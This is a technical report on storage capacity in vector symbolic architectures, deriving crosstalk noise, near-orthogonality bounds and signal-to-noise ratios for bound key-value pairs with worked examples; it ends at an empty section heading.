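# Crosstalk noise and storage capacity when many bound pairs share one vector

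## Storing several key–value pairs in one vector

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) represents each symbol, such as a word, a colour or the name of a field in a form, as its own long list of random numbers, called a vector. A few arithmetic operations turn these vectors into others of the same length, so one vector can represent a whole record or a short sequence. VSAs date from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when critics of neural networks doubted that patterns of activity over many units could represent structured information, such as who did what to whom in a sentence. Plate (1991), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, proposed compressing variable bindings, short sequences and frames into a vector of fixed width, with a separate memory to clean up the noisy output. The family has since grown, and *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part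 I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve models.

Crosstalk noise limits how many key–value pairs one vector can hold. Each added pair makes all the others harder to read accurately, and past some number too many readings are wrong. That number depends on the length of the vectors, the number of possible answers and the error rate the user will accept.

### The operations

Codewords are the fixed vectors that stand for symbols. The simplest are bipolar vectors, whose N components are each +1 or −1, chosen independently with equal probability. The codebook is the list of all D codewords that could be an answer.

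This report measures the similarity of two vectors by their dot product or their cosine. The dot product multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the results. For bipolar vectors, it equals the number of positions where the signs agree minus the number where they differ, so it ranges from −N to N. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Since every bipolar vector has length √N, the cosine of two bipolar vectors is their dot product divided by N. Two independent random codewords agree in about half of their positions, so their cosine is close to zero and they are near-orthogonal. As Kleyko and colleagues explain, the number of near-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so D can be far larger than N.

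Superposition adds vectors component by component, and the sum resembles each vector that went into it. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) compares this to a multiple-exposure photograph, in which each object stays recognisable. But a plain sum does not record which items were paired. Adding the codewords for red, circle, blue and triangle gives the same vector whether the circle was red or blue.

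Binding preserves which value belongs to which key by combining a key vector k and a value vector v into a third vector of the same dimension. For bipolar vectors, whose components are all +1 or −1, binding can multiply the two component by component, written k∘v. The product is also bipolar and, for random inputs, resembles neither k nor v. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, name near-orthogonality to both inputs as the goal of binding. Unbinding multiplies the product by k again. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, k∘(k∘v) equals v exactly.

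The memory vector x is the superposition of M bound pairs:

x = k₁∘v₁ + k₂∘v₂ + … + k_M∘v_M

Unbinding it with the first key gives

k₁∘x = v₁ + k₁∘k₂∘v₂ + … + k₁∘k_M∘v_M

The first term is the answer, and the remaining M − 1 terms are crosstalk noise from the other pairs. A cleanup memory removes this noise by comparing the noisy vector with the codewords and returning the most similar one. The simplest version stores the codewords in a list and computes D dot products, as Plate did in his simulations.

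Other schemes bind keys to values with different arithmetic. Plate's holographic reduced representation (HRR) uses vectors of Gaussian random numbers and binds them by circular convolution, which sums products of key and value components in N groups and has an approximate inverse for unbinding. Kanerva's *Fully Distributed Representation* uses strings of 0s and 1s and binds them with exclusive OR (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ. Applying XOR again with the same key undoes the binding.

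### Two pairs in eight dimensions

In a small example, the record to store is "colour = red, shape = circle", so M = 2. The codebook contains red, blue, circle and square, so D = 4. Each vector has N = 8 components.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour (key) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| shape (key) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
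| red | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| blue | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| circle | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| square | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| colour∘red | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| shape∘circle | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| memory vector x | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| colour∘x | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
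| leftover: colour∘shape∘circle | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The row colour∘x is the answer to "what colour?" before cleanup. It equals red plus the leftover, component by component. Its score against each codeword, the dot product, therefore splits into two parts:

| Codeword | From red | From the leftover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| blue | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| circle | −2 | 0 | −2 |
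| square | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Red has the highest score, so cleanup replaces the noisy vector with the exact codeword for red. Querying for the shape also works, with circle scoring 6, blue 2, and red and square −2 each. Crosstalk lowered circle's score by 2 and raised the score of blue by 2. Blue is one of the three distractors, the codewords in the codebook that are not the right answer. With only eight dimensions, an unlucky draw of signs could easily have given a distractor the highest score. Real systems use vectors with hundreds or thousands of components.

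The two keys in this example are exactly orthogonal, but crosstalk still occurs. Its size depends on how closely the triple product colour∘shape∘circle aligns with the codewords. This leftover product also has a score of 6 against colour∘x, level with red, but cleanup cannot return it because the codebook does not contain it. Kanerva makes the same observation about a record with three fields (name = Pat, sex = male, age = 66) in 10,000 bits, which he combines by taking the majority value at each position. Probing the record with "name" gives a string that differs from Pat in about 25% of its bits, against about 50% for an unrelated codeword. Two leftover products are as close to this string as Pat is, but neither is in the cleanup memory, so they act only as noise.

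### Why the length stays fixed

Binding with the outer product, an older method, avoids most of this interference. The outer product of a key and a value is the N × N table of each component of the key multiplied by each component of the value. A memory can add up these tables, one for each pair, and multiply the sum by a key to retrieve a value. Reading with k₁ gives v₁ times the dot product of k₁ with itself, plus v₂ times the dot product of k₁ with k₂, and so on. In the example above, the second dot product is zero, so the reading would be eight times red, with no crosstalk.

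The outer product takes 64 numbers instead of 8, and the count rises with every level of nesting. In Plate's example, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", the record for "Mark ate the fish" is a value in a larger record. If the codewords have 512 components, an outer product of two of them has 262,144, and binding that to one more key gives 134,217,728. A record would also differ in size from the codewords in it, so the two could not be directly added or compared with a dot product. Smolensky, whose tensor product representation (1990) binds in this way, suggested a hard limit on the depth of nesting.

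Circular convolution keeps the length at N by compressing the table. For three components the bound vector is

t₀ = k₀v₀ + k₂v₁ + k₁v₂
t₁ = k₁v₀ + k₀v₁ + k₂v₂
t₂ = k₂v₀ + k₁v₁ + k₀v₂

Each of the nine entries of the outer product appears in exactly one sum, and each sum follows a diagonal of the table, wrapping round at the edge. Ordinary convolution sums the same diagonals without wrapping, so it returns 2N − 1 numbers, and binding that result with another vector of length N returns 3N − 2. Componentwise multiplication keeps only the main diagonal. After any of these reductions, orthogonal keys no longer guarantee that a value can be read without noise.

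Nested structures still get noisier as they grow, whereas the outer product would have needed more storage. The full encoding of the sentence about hunger and the fish, for example, is a sum of five terms that share the same 512 numbers. Plate concedes that researchers had generally preferred matrix memories to convolution memories for plain pairs, citing their capacity and the fewer constraints they place on the vectors. He bases his case for convolution on nested structure. Kleyko and colleagues add that a constant dimension is a mathematical convenience and that some applications may need to change the dimension.

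### Recognition and reconstruction

Plate explains that several pairs of vectors, each vector N numbers long, can share one vector of N numbers because the memory vector stores them with very poor fidelity. It contains enough information to identify which codewords went into it, but far too little to rebuild their components. In the small example, five of the eight components of colour∘x are zero and don't indicate the signs in red, but the other three are enough to pick red out of four candidates. The exact components come from the cleanup memory, which already stores them.

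Identifying one of D equally likely items takes log₂ D bits, regardless of the length of the vectors that represent them. M pairs whose keys and values both come from a set of D items therefore take about 2M log₂ D bits. In Plate's example, three pairs drawn from 1,024 items take 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 bits, or slightly fewer because the pairs have no order. He reports that random vectors of 512 components hold three such pairs comfortably. Reconstructing six arbitrary 512-component vectors would instead require recovering 3,072 independent numbers from 512.

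Sixty bits in 512 floating-point numbers is about 0.12 bits per number. Plate grants that this is not very efficient but does not regard it as critical when the aim is to store complex structure. The 60-bit count assumes that the reader must find out the keys as well as the values. If the keys are known in advance, as in a record with fixed fields, the three values amount to only 30 bits.

### Three meanings of capacity

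Storage capacity here means the largest number of pairs, M, that can be read back at a stated error rate for given N and D. The error rate refers to different events in different papers, and some papers measure capacity in bits, so their figures are often not comparable.

One meaning concerns a single query. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) count a reading as correct when the right codeword scores higher than all D − 1 distractors, and write ε for the probability that it does not. With pure guessing, ε is 1 − 1/D. How far ε falls below that level depends on D and on the signal-to-noise ratio s, which is the gap between the mean scores of the right and a wrong codeword divided by the standard deviation of a score. For random codewords and many pairs, s is about √(N/M). Frady, Kleyko and Sommer used the name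 signal-to-noise ratio in an earlier version, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), and changed it to "sensitivity" in the 2018 paper.

A stricter definition of capacity requires every query to succeed. If each of M readings failed independently with probability ε, the probability that all were correct would be (1 − ε)^M. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.01, that is about 37%, so there would usually be at least one error even though each reading is 99% reliable. Plate defines capacity by the probability of at least one error over the whole memory vector. He also makes the task harder by assuming that the reader does not know which keys the vector contains. The reader must then test every key–value combination, on the order of D² of them, and reject all those that were never stored. Clarkson and colleagues instead fix a task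 and a tolerable failure probability, and ask how large the dimension must be.

Capacity can also mean the amount of information recovered. A reading that is right with probability p = 1 − ε, and otherwise lands on any distractor with equal chance, yields

p log₂(pD) + (1 − p) log₂[D(1 − p)/(D − 1)]

bits, according to Frady and colleagues. This is log₂ D for perfect recall and zero for guessing. The sum over all M pairs divided by N is the information rate, in bits per dimension. Its maximum over M is what Frady and colleagues call memory capacity, and it falls at a number of pairs where a fair share of the individual readings is already wrong.

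The three measures can give very different results for the same memory vector. With 100 pairs, a codebook of 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and ε = 0.1, nine queries in ten succeed. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is about 3 in 100,000. The information recovered is still about 382 of the 475 bits stored.

Papers differ in their notation as well as their definitions. The notation here follows Frady and colleagues, and ε refers to a single query unless stated otherwise. Clarkson and colleagues write m for the dimension, d for the number of symbols and δ for the failure probability. The comparison below covers two other sources.

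| Symbol | Meaning | Plate | Kleyko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | dimension of every vector | n | D |
| M | number of stored pairs | k | m |
| D | number of codewords in the codebook | m | N |
| ε | probability of an error | q, for the whole memory vector | 1 − p_corr, for one query |
| s | signal-to-noise ratio | no symbol | no symbol |

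## Near-orthogonality of random vectors

Crosstalk noise comes from the small overlaps between independent random codewords. Their typical size depends only on the dimension N, while the largest overlap in a codebook also depends on the number of codewords D.

### The cosine of two random codewords

Let u and v be independent random bipolar vectors. Their cosine is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_N v_N) / N

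Each product u_i v_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The N products are independent, so the variance of their sum is N. The cosine is this sum divided by N, so it has mean 0, variance N/N² = 1/N, and standard deviation 1/√N.

The standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors is 0.35 in 8 dimensions, 0.1 in 100 and 0.01 in 10,000. In 8 dimensions, about 29% of random pairs have a cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability of a cosine that large is below 10⁻⁵³.

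Only one of the two vectors has to be random. If u is any fixed bipolar vector and the components of v are independent fair coin flips, the products u_i v_i are also independent fair coin flips. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) similarly states that the expected dot product of two independent real unit vectors is zero if at least one of them is equally likely to point in any direction.

### How many codewords fit under a given coherence

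The coherence of a codebook is the largest absolute cosine between any two different codewords. In a large codebook it is far above the typical cosine, because it is the maximum over all pairs, and a million codewords form about 500 billion pairs.

Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, bound the coherence of random bipolar codewords in two steps. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its mean. For one pair of codewords and a limit μ, it gives

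P(|cos(u, v)| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−μ²N/2)

They then apply the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. This holds even if the events depend on each other, as they do here, where each codeword belongs to many pairs. There are fewer than D²/2 pairs, so

P(coherence ≥ μ) ≤ D² exp(−μ²N/2)

To keep this probability below some δ, it is enough to choose

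N ≥ (2/μ²) ln(D²/δ)

Here δ is the chance of drawing a bad codebook, whereas ε is the chance of a wrong reading. For a million codewords, a limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, D²/δ is 10¹⁴ and its natural logarithm is 32.24. Multiplying by 200 gives about 6,450 dimensions. At that size, the standard deviation of a single cosine is about 0.0125, so the limit is about eight standard deviations from the mean. Hoeffding's inequality slightly overestimates the number of dimensions needed, and treating the cosines as normally distributed gives about 5,850.

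The table shows the dimensions that the formula requires for other codebooks, again with δ = 0.01.

| Codewords D | Cosines under 0.2 | Cosines under 0.1 | Cosines under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 560 | 2,240 | 8,960 |
| 1,000 | 920 | 3,680 | 14,740 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,610 | 6,450 | 25,790 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,300 | 9,210 | 36,840 |

Adding codewords requires relatively few extra dimensions. At a limit of μ = 0.1, each thousandfold increase in D adds about 2,760 dimensions. A stricter limit requires many more, since halving μ quadruples N. Solving the formula for D gives √δ exp(μ²N/4), so 10,000 dimensions can hold about seven billion codewords with all cosines under 0.1.

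For small codebooks, the condition is stricter than most applications need. A codebook of 27 symbols in 1,000 dimensions has 351 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has a cosine above 0.1 is about 40%. One such pair hardly affects how well the other symbols can be read.

Thomas and colleagues extend the bound to Gaussian codewords and to other distributions whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. These codewords differ in length, so the exponent is multiplied by the ratio of the shortest codeword's squared length to the longest codeword's squared length. This ratio approaches 1 as N grows.

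### The Welch bound

A designer could also choose codewords deliberately instead of drawing them at random. As long as D is no larger than N, real vectors can be exactly orthogonal, with a coherence of zero. Bipolar vectors can manage this in some dimensions, such as powers of two. Beyond N vectors, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the least possible coherence:

μ ≥ √[(D − N) / (N(D − 1))]

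Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, set out the standard argument for a lower bound on the largest cosine between D codewords of N components. The D² cosines form a square table with ones on the diagonal, since each codeword's cosine with itself is 1. The table's eigenvalues therefore add up to D, and at most N of them are nonzero because the codewords have only N components. N numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues, whose sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines, add up to at least D²/N. Subtracting the D ones on the diagonal leaves at least D(D − N)/N, spread over D(D − 1) entries. The mean squared cosine between different codewords is therefore at least (D − N)/(N(D − 1)), and the largest cosine in absolute value is at least the square root of that.

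Three vectors in a plane, 120° apart, meet the Welch bound. Every cosine between them is −1/2, so their coherence is 1/2, which equals the bound for D = 3 and N = 2. Five vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reach the smallest possible mean squared cosine, 0.375. But neighbours in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81, so the coherence is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61. Sets that reach the minimum mean squared cosine are called tight frames. A tight frame reaches the Welch bound only if all its cosines also have the same absolute value, which makes it an equiangular tight frame. These exist only for some combinations of N and D.

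For a million codewords in 6,450 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0124. The random code in the example guarantees only that overlaps stay within 0.1, about eight times the bound. However, the mean squared cosine of random codewords is 1/N, only 0.65% above the minimum. Careful design can therefore shrink the worst overlaps but barely reduce the typical ones.

The worst overlaps matter when a memory must work whatever it stores. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) analyse sums of codewords without keys, where a threshold on each dot product determines whether a codeword is present. Even if an adversary chooses the codewords, Gaussian random codes allow perfect detection of up to about √(N/log D) of them, and equiangular tight frames about √N, ignoring constant factors. If the codewords are chosen at random, nearly tight frames with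 low coherence can handle on the order of N/log D. Random keys bring a memory of bound pairs closer to the random case.

### Binding with a random key

Unbinding the memory vector with key k₁ returns v₁ plus unwanted terms such as k₁∘k₂∘v₂. The dot product of this term with any codeword w is the sum over all components of

k₁ᵢ k₂ᵢ v₂ᵢ wᵢ

If k₂ is random and independent of the other three vectors, each of these products is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The cosine between the unwanted term and w then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√N, whatever v₂ and w are, even if they are the same codeword.

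If a record stores "wall = red" and "door = red", reading the wall's colour returns red plus wall∘door∘red. On average, the extra term neither raises nor lowers the score of red, even though red is one of its factors.

Random keys also stop similar values from adding up, so the values themselves need not be random. In a plain sum, a hundred vectors for slightly different shades of red would reinforce their common direction and mask anything else in the sum. If each shade is bound to a separate random key, the hundred products are near-orthogonal, because the dot product of any two contains two independent keys.

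Kleyko and colleagues note that work on capacity usually assumes the vectors in the superposition are random and dissimilar. Random keys largely satisfy this assumption for the bound pairs, even when the values are similar. They do not reduce similarities within the codebook, where the correct value must be distinguished from similar entries.

### Reused and similar keys

Reusing a key removes this protection. If k₂ equals k₁, then k₁∘k₂∘v₂ is v₂, and unbinding returns v₁ + v₂, both at full strength. Cleanup cannot distinguish the intended value from the other.

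When two keys are similar, unbinding with k₁ also lets part of v₂ leak through. The dot product of k₁∘k₂∘v₂ with v₂ is the sum of k₁ᵢk₂ᵢ, because each component of v₂ squares to 1. This sum equals N times the cosine of the two keys. Keys that agree in three quarters of their components have a cosine of 0.5, so v₂ leaks through at half strength. Orthogonal keys, like those in the eight-dimensional example, prevent this leak but not the rest of the crosstalk.

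Keys can also repeat by accident. Frady and colleagues analyse sequences in which each position's key comes from applying the same operation repeatedly, such as a fixed reordering of the components. Their theory requires these keys to stay independent for on the order of N steps. If the reordering restored the original order after ten steps, the first and eleventh items would share a key.

In one of Plate's examples, an HRR with 512 components encodes "Mark ate the fish" using keys for the roles in the sentence. The key for "the one who eats" is the sum of a general agent vector and a random vector specific to that role. Reading the sentence with this exact key gave Mark a score of 0.62. With the general agent vector alone, Mark still scored highest, but at 0.40. The two keys have an expected cosine of about 0.71, and the signal shrinks by the same factor.

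His encoding of "John saw Mark" shows crosstalk between similar keys. Circular convolution is commutative, so unbinding with John gives his role in the sentence. The correct role, the one who sees, scored 0.66, but the role of the one seen also scored 0.45 because it is bound to Mark, whose vector resembles John's. In "John saw the fish", where the vectors for John and the fish have nothing in common, this wrong role was not among the three best matches.

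### When codewords resemble each other

After unbinding, the wanted value has no key attached, so every codeword similar to it also gets a high score. Plate works out this effect for the question "who ate the fish?" He represents each person as the sum of three random vectors ("being", "person" and an identity vector unique to that individual) and scales the sum to an expected length of 1. Any two people share two of their three vectors, so their expected cosine is 2/3.

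The encoded sentence is a sum of three vectors, scaled in the same way: a label for eating, the agent role bound to Mark, and the object role bound to the fish. Once the agent role is unbound, each person's score has one part from the shared features and another from the identity vector. Plate calculates the following values for 512 dimensions.

| Part of the score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
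| shared features (the same for everyone) | 0.385 | 0.050 |
| Mark's identity | 0.192 | 0.034 |
| another person's identity | 0 | 0.029 |

Mark's mean score is 0.577 and everyone else's is 0.385. Noise in the shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so their order depends only on the identity parts.

Plate derives a lower limit on the probability of success by calculating the probability that Mark's identity part lies above a threshold and everyone else's lies below it. With the best threshold, the limit is 0.996 for three other people and 0.984 for a hundred.

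These limits are conservative because, as Plate points out, Mark can fall below the threshold and still have the highest score. Comparing the identity parts gives a difference with mean 0.192 and standard deviation 0.045. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, as Plate's calculation assumes, each rival outscores Mark about once in 100,000 draws. The probability of naming Mark is then above 0.9999 with three rivals and about 0.999 with a hundred. If the complete scores were treated as independent, each rival would appear to score higher than Mark about 1% of the time, because the shared noise would be counted twice instead of cancelling.

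The probabilities refer to the random choice of vectors. Once someone has fixed the codebook, this sentence either always decodes correctly or never does.

Similar codewords are still harder to tell apart. Suppose the right codeword and a distractor have a cosine of ρ, and the noise is equally strong in all directions. The gap between their mean scores is 1 − ρ times as large as it would be for unrelated codewords. The noise in the difference between the scores depends on the distance between the codewords, so it shrinks less, to √(1 − ρ) times its size for unrelated codewords. The ratio of the gap to the noise therefore also falls by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Recovering the same reliability with the same number of pairs takes about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many dimensions, which is three times as many for Plate's people and a hundred times as many for two codewords with a cosine of 0.99.

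Wrong answers tend to be similar to the right one. When Plate retrieved the agent of "Mark ate the fish" in his simulation, the runners-up were John at 0.47 and Paul at 0.41, so an error would most likely have named another person rather than a fish or a role. Such an error may be better or worse than a random one, depending on how the system uses the answer.

### Trained and optimised codes

In the 2017 version of their theory, Frady and colleagues tested whether learning could find better codewords than random ones. They built a linear recurrent network, which multiplies its state by a fixed matrix at each step and adds the codeword of the next letter. The state had 1,000 components, and the alphabet had 27 symbols. The matrix was random and unitary, so it preserved the length of every vector, and it supplied the keys for the positions. They started the codewords and the vectors used for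 reading at Gaussian random values, then adjusted both by gradient descent to recall the letter from a set number of steps earlier. They reset the state to zero after every 500 letters.

Training raised accuracy to the level the theory predicts for random codes, but no higher. When the network held so many letters that errors were already common, training for too long could lower accuracy. The paper concludes that typical learning algorithms such as backpropagation could not raise the capacity above that of random codes.

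The Welch argument helps to explain this. A sequence of 500 letters has 500 × 27 = 13,500 possible combinations of position and letter, each with its own vector in 1,000 dimensions. The mean squared overlap of so many vectors cannot fall below about 0.00093, which is only 7% less than the 0.001 for random vectors. Training the reading vectors separately does not avoid this limit, because Borobia and colleagues prove it for any linear readout that gives each vector a score of 1 for itself. For sequences of 100 letters, the same calculation allows a 37% reduction. But the matrix was fixed, so training could adjust only the 27 codewords, not each of the 2,700 combinations separately.

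Frady and colleagues' experiment covers one kind of network and one training method, and its letters were all equally likely, so the network had no frequent symbols to favour. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examines trained models that represent more features than they have dimensions, and finds that the most important features are nearly orthogonal while less important ones overlap more. A random code spreads its overlaps evenly over all symbols, so a code that gives frequent symbols the directions with the least overlap might make fewer errors on average.

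Later tests on related tasks give mixed results. In *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026), learned orthogonal addresses, which serve as keys, beat Gaussian ones in some experiments with noise. They did not consistently beat an ordinary neural network trained directly on noisy inputs, and the paper claims no general advantage for them. Sparse addresses, built from random signed parts, performed about as well as Gaussian ones.

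Borobia and colleagues compared 40 published matrices from trained models with random codes of the same shape. Of the 40, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into a large set of directions. For each code, they calculated the lowest mean squared crosstalk that any linear readout could achieve and divided it by the theoretical minimum. This ratio was 1.0000 to 1.0005 for random codes and higher for all 40 trained codes, at 1.0055 to 1.2018. When they trained autoencoders on a copy of a model with random weights, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. They conclude that the extra crosstalk reflects what the original model had learned. Because random vectors come close to the minimum without any training, a ratio near 1 does not show that a code is well trained.

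The same researchers also trained 400 small networks, and in one case learning did help. Networks trained to minimise the fourth power of their errors could guarantee the recovery of more simultaneously active features than an untrained code. The advantage shrank from a factor of 1.42 at the smallest width to 1.18 at the largest, 400 dimensions. Networks trained on squared errors did far worse than random codes, with 19 to 32 times the minimum crosstalk. The experiments did not involve keys and values, so they bear only indirectly on the storage of bound pairs.

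Deterministic constructions avoid the variation between random draws and need no training. One option is to use low-discrepancy sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random numbers do. According to the survey *Learning from Hypervectors* (2023), vectors built from these sequences can work at the first attempt, while pseudo-random ones may need several draws to reach a stable accuracy. However, they can need extra hardware, such as look-up tables that grow with the dimension. Above about 5,000 dimensions, random vectors are so close to orthogonal that most of the advantage disappears, and the survey does not recommend the sequences as a general replacement. Another option is to use codewords from error-correcting codes, as in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025). These codes can guarantee a limit on the cosine between any two vectors.

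## Crosstalk noise when one pair is read out

Unbinding the memory vector x with its first key k₁ returns the wanted value v₁ plus M − 1 unwanted terms, one for each of the other pairs. With random keys, each unwanted term overlaps very little with a given codeword, but the overlaps add up.

### The scores of right and wrong codewords

The score of a codeword w is its dot product with k₁∘x. For the right codeword, v₁, the wanted value contributes exactly N, because each of the N components of v₁ squares to 1. Each of the M − 1 unwanted terms contributes a sum of N products. Because the keys are random, all N(M − 1) products are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent numbers add, so the right codeword's score has mean N and variance N(M − 1).

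The wanted value v₁ also adds noise to a distractor's score. The dot product of the distractor with v₁ is a sum of N random ±1 terms, which has variance N, and the other terms add variance N(M − 1) as before. The distractor's score therefore has mean 0 and variance NM. The same is true of distractors stored in the memory under other keys.

The gap between the two means is N, and the standard deviation of a distractor's score is √(NM). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

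s = N / √(NM) = √(N/M)

Dividing by the right codeword's standard deviation instead gives √(N/(M − 1)), which is only 0.5% higher for 100 pairs. Each score is a sum of many independent coin flips and therefore closely follows a normal distribution, so s can be converted into an error probability.

With N = 10,000 and M = 100, the right codeword scores 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 995. Distractors score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so s is 10. In the earlier example with eight dimensions and two pairs, s was only 2. Red's expected score was 8, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and its actual score was 6. The three distractors, with a standard deviation of 4, scored 2, −2 and −2.

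M counts only the pairs the memory holds. Frady and colleagues analyse sequences in which some positions are empty, and find that an empty position adds nothing to the noise. A form with 100 fields, 10 of them completed, has M = 10.

### Why a cosine of 0.1 is enough

Multiplying by a bipolar key flips some signs but leaves the length of a vector unchanged. Each component of x is a sum of M signs and has variance M, so the squared length of x is about NM. The right value has length √N and a mean score of N. Its cosine with the unbound vector is therefore about

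N / (√N × √(NM)) = 1/√M

With 100 pairs, the cosine between the unbound vector and the correct value is 0.1, an angle of about 84°, and raising the dimension N does not increase the cosine. When N = 10,000, the value has length 100 and the noise has length 995, so noise makes up 99% of the unbound vector's squared length.

Cleanup can still recognise the value because the noise points in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 995 typically has a component of only 995/√10,000, or about 10, along any given direction, while the value has a component of 100 along its own. An unrelated codeword's cosine with the unbound vector has a standard deviation of 1/√N = 0.01, so the value's cosine of 0.1 is ten standard deviations. This ratio is s, since (1/√M)/(1/√N) = √(N/M).

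The same effect appears in the signs of the components. With 100 pairs, each component of the unbound vector is the sum of the correct sign and 99 random signs. On average, 5,000 of the 10,000 components have the same sign as the value, 4,204 have the opposite sign and 796 are zero. A single component is very weak evidence, but across the whole vector matches outnumber mismatches by 796. For an unrelated codeword, the two counts would typically differ by only about 100, so the value is easy to identify.

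The cosine depends only on the number of pairs, whereas s also depends on the dimension:

| Pairs M | Cosine with the right value | s for N = 1,000 | s for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 5 |

A fixed cosine threshold is therefore a poor test of whether a reading is reliable, because a cosine of 0.1 is convincing in 10,000 dimensions but weak in 1,000.

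The noise level can also be computed from the memory vector x without knowing M, because the score of a random codeword that was never stored has a standard deviation exactly equal to the length of x. But the length of the unbound vector does not show whether a key is in the memory. Unbinding with an unused key gives a sum of M random vectors, with no stored value among them, and that sum is exactly as long as x.

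### Other kinds of codeword

Bipolar vectors make the derivation easy, but s hardly depends on them. Frady and colleagues derive the mean and variance of the scores for codewords whose components come from any distribution, as long as all components are independent and binding preserves their mean and variance. Let c be one component of a codeword, with mean 0 and variance V. Their formulas then become:

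| | Mean score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| right codeword | NV | N[Var(c²) + (M − 1)V²] |
| distractor | 0 | NMV² |

The signal comes from multiplying each component by itself, which gives V on average, while the noise comes from products of independent components, each with variance V². The gap is NV and a distractor's standard deviation is √(NMV²). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation cancels V and leaves √(N/M).

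The shape of the distribution matters only through Var(c²), the variance of the squared components, which is 0 for bipolar components and 2V² for Gaussian ones. With the correct codeword's standard deviation in the denominator, the ratio is √(N/(M − 1)) for bipolar codewords and √(N/(M + 1)) for Gaussian ones. The bipolar ratio is 1.7 times the Gaussian ratio for two pairs, but only 1% larger for 100 pairs.

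In their simulations of sequence recall, the same theory fitted bipolar codes, HRR, and a variant of HRR whose components are complex numbers of length 1. For the complex codes, each component must count as two numbers in N, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part.

Sparse codewords, in which most components are zero, follow the same rule. Suppose 10% of the components of each codeword are nonzero, at +1 or −1. With N = 10,000, the right codeword's mean score falls from 10,000 to 1,000. But two unrelated codewords are both nonzero in only about 1% of positions, so each of the 100 stored pairs adds a variance of 100 instead of 10,000. The standard deviation falls from 1,000 to 100, so s remains 10. Frady and colleagues found that sparsity had essentially no effect on accuracy until every component was zero. The zeros have to be in the values, because with componentwise multiplication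 a zero in a key would erase that component of the value.

Very sparse codewords lose some reliability, according to the full formula. If a fraction q of the components is nonzero, Var(c²)/V² is 1/q − 1. For 100 pairs in 10,000 dimensions, the ratio based on the right codeword's standard deviation is 9.6 at q = 10% and 7.1 at q = 1%. The loss arises because some codewords have more nonzero components than others by chance, so giving every codeword the same number of nonzero components removes it.

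The result √(N/M) requires codewords with a mean of zero, although Frady and colleagues describe it as independent of the codewords' statistical moments. Their variance formula omits terms that appear when the mean is not zero, and these terms can be large. For example, if 100 codewords of random 0s and 1s are bound to their positions by reordering their components and then summed, every component of the sum is close to 50. A codeword with more 1s than average then scores higher whatever the memory holds. In 10,000 dimensions, the number of 1s has a standard deviation of 50, which shifts scores by about 50 × 50 = 2,500. The gap between the right codeword and a distractor is also 2,500, so s is about 1 instead of 10. Subtracting ½ from every component before storage solves the problem because it turns the codewords into bipolar vectors at half scale.

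The formula also assumes that all the stored values have about the same length, which may not be true when the values are data rather than codewords. *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) combines several inputs to a neural network in one vector, and writes the result of unbinding one of them in the same way, as the wanted input plus noise. One of its designs uses random bipolar keys and componentwise multiplication. These keys randomise the signs of the other inputs' components but not their sizes, so each of those inputs adds a variance equal to its squared length to the score of a bipolar codeword. An input ten times as long as the others therefore causes as much noise as a hundred of the others would.

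### The three parts of an HRR reading

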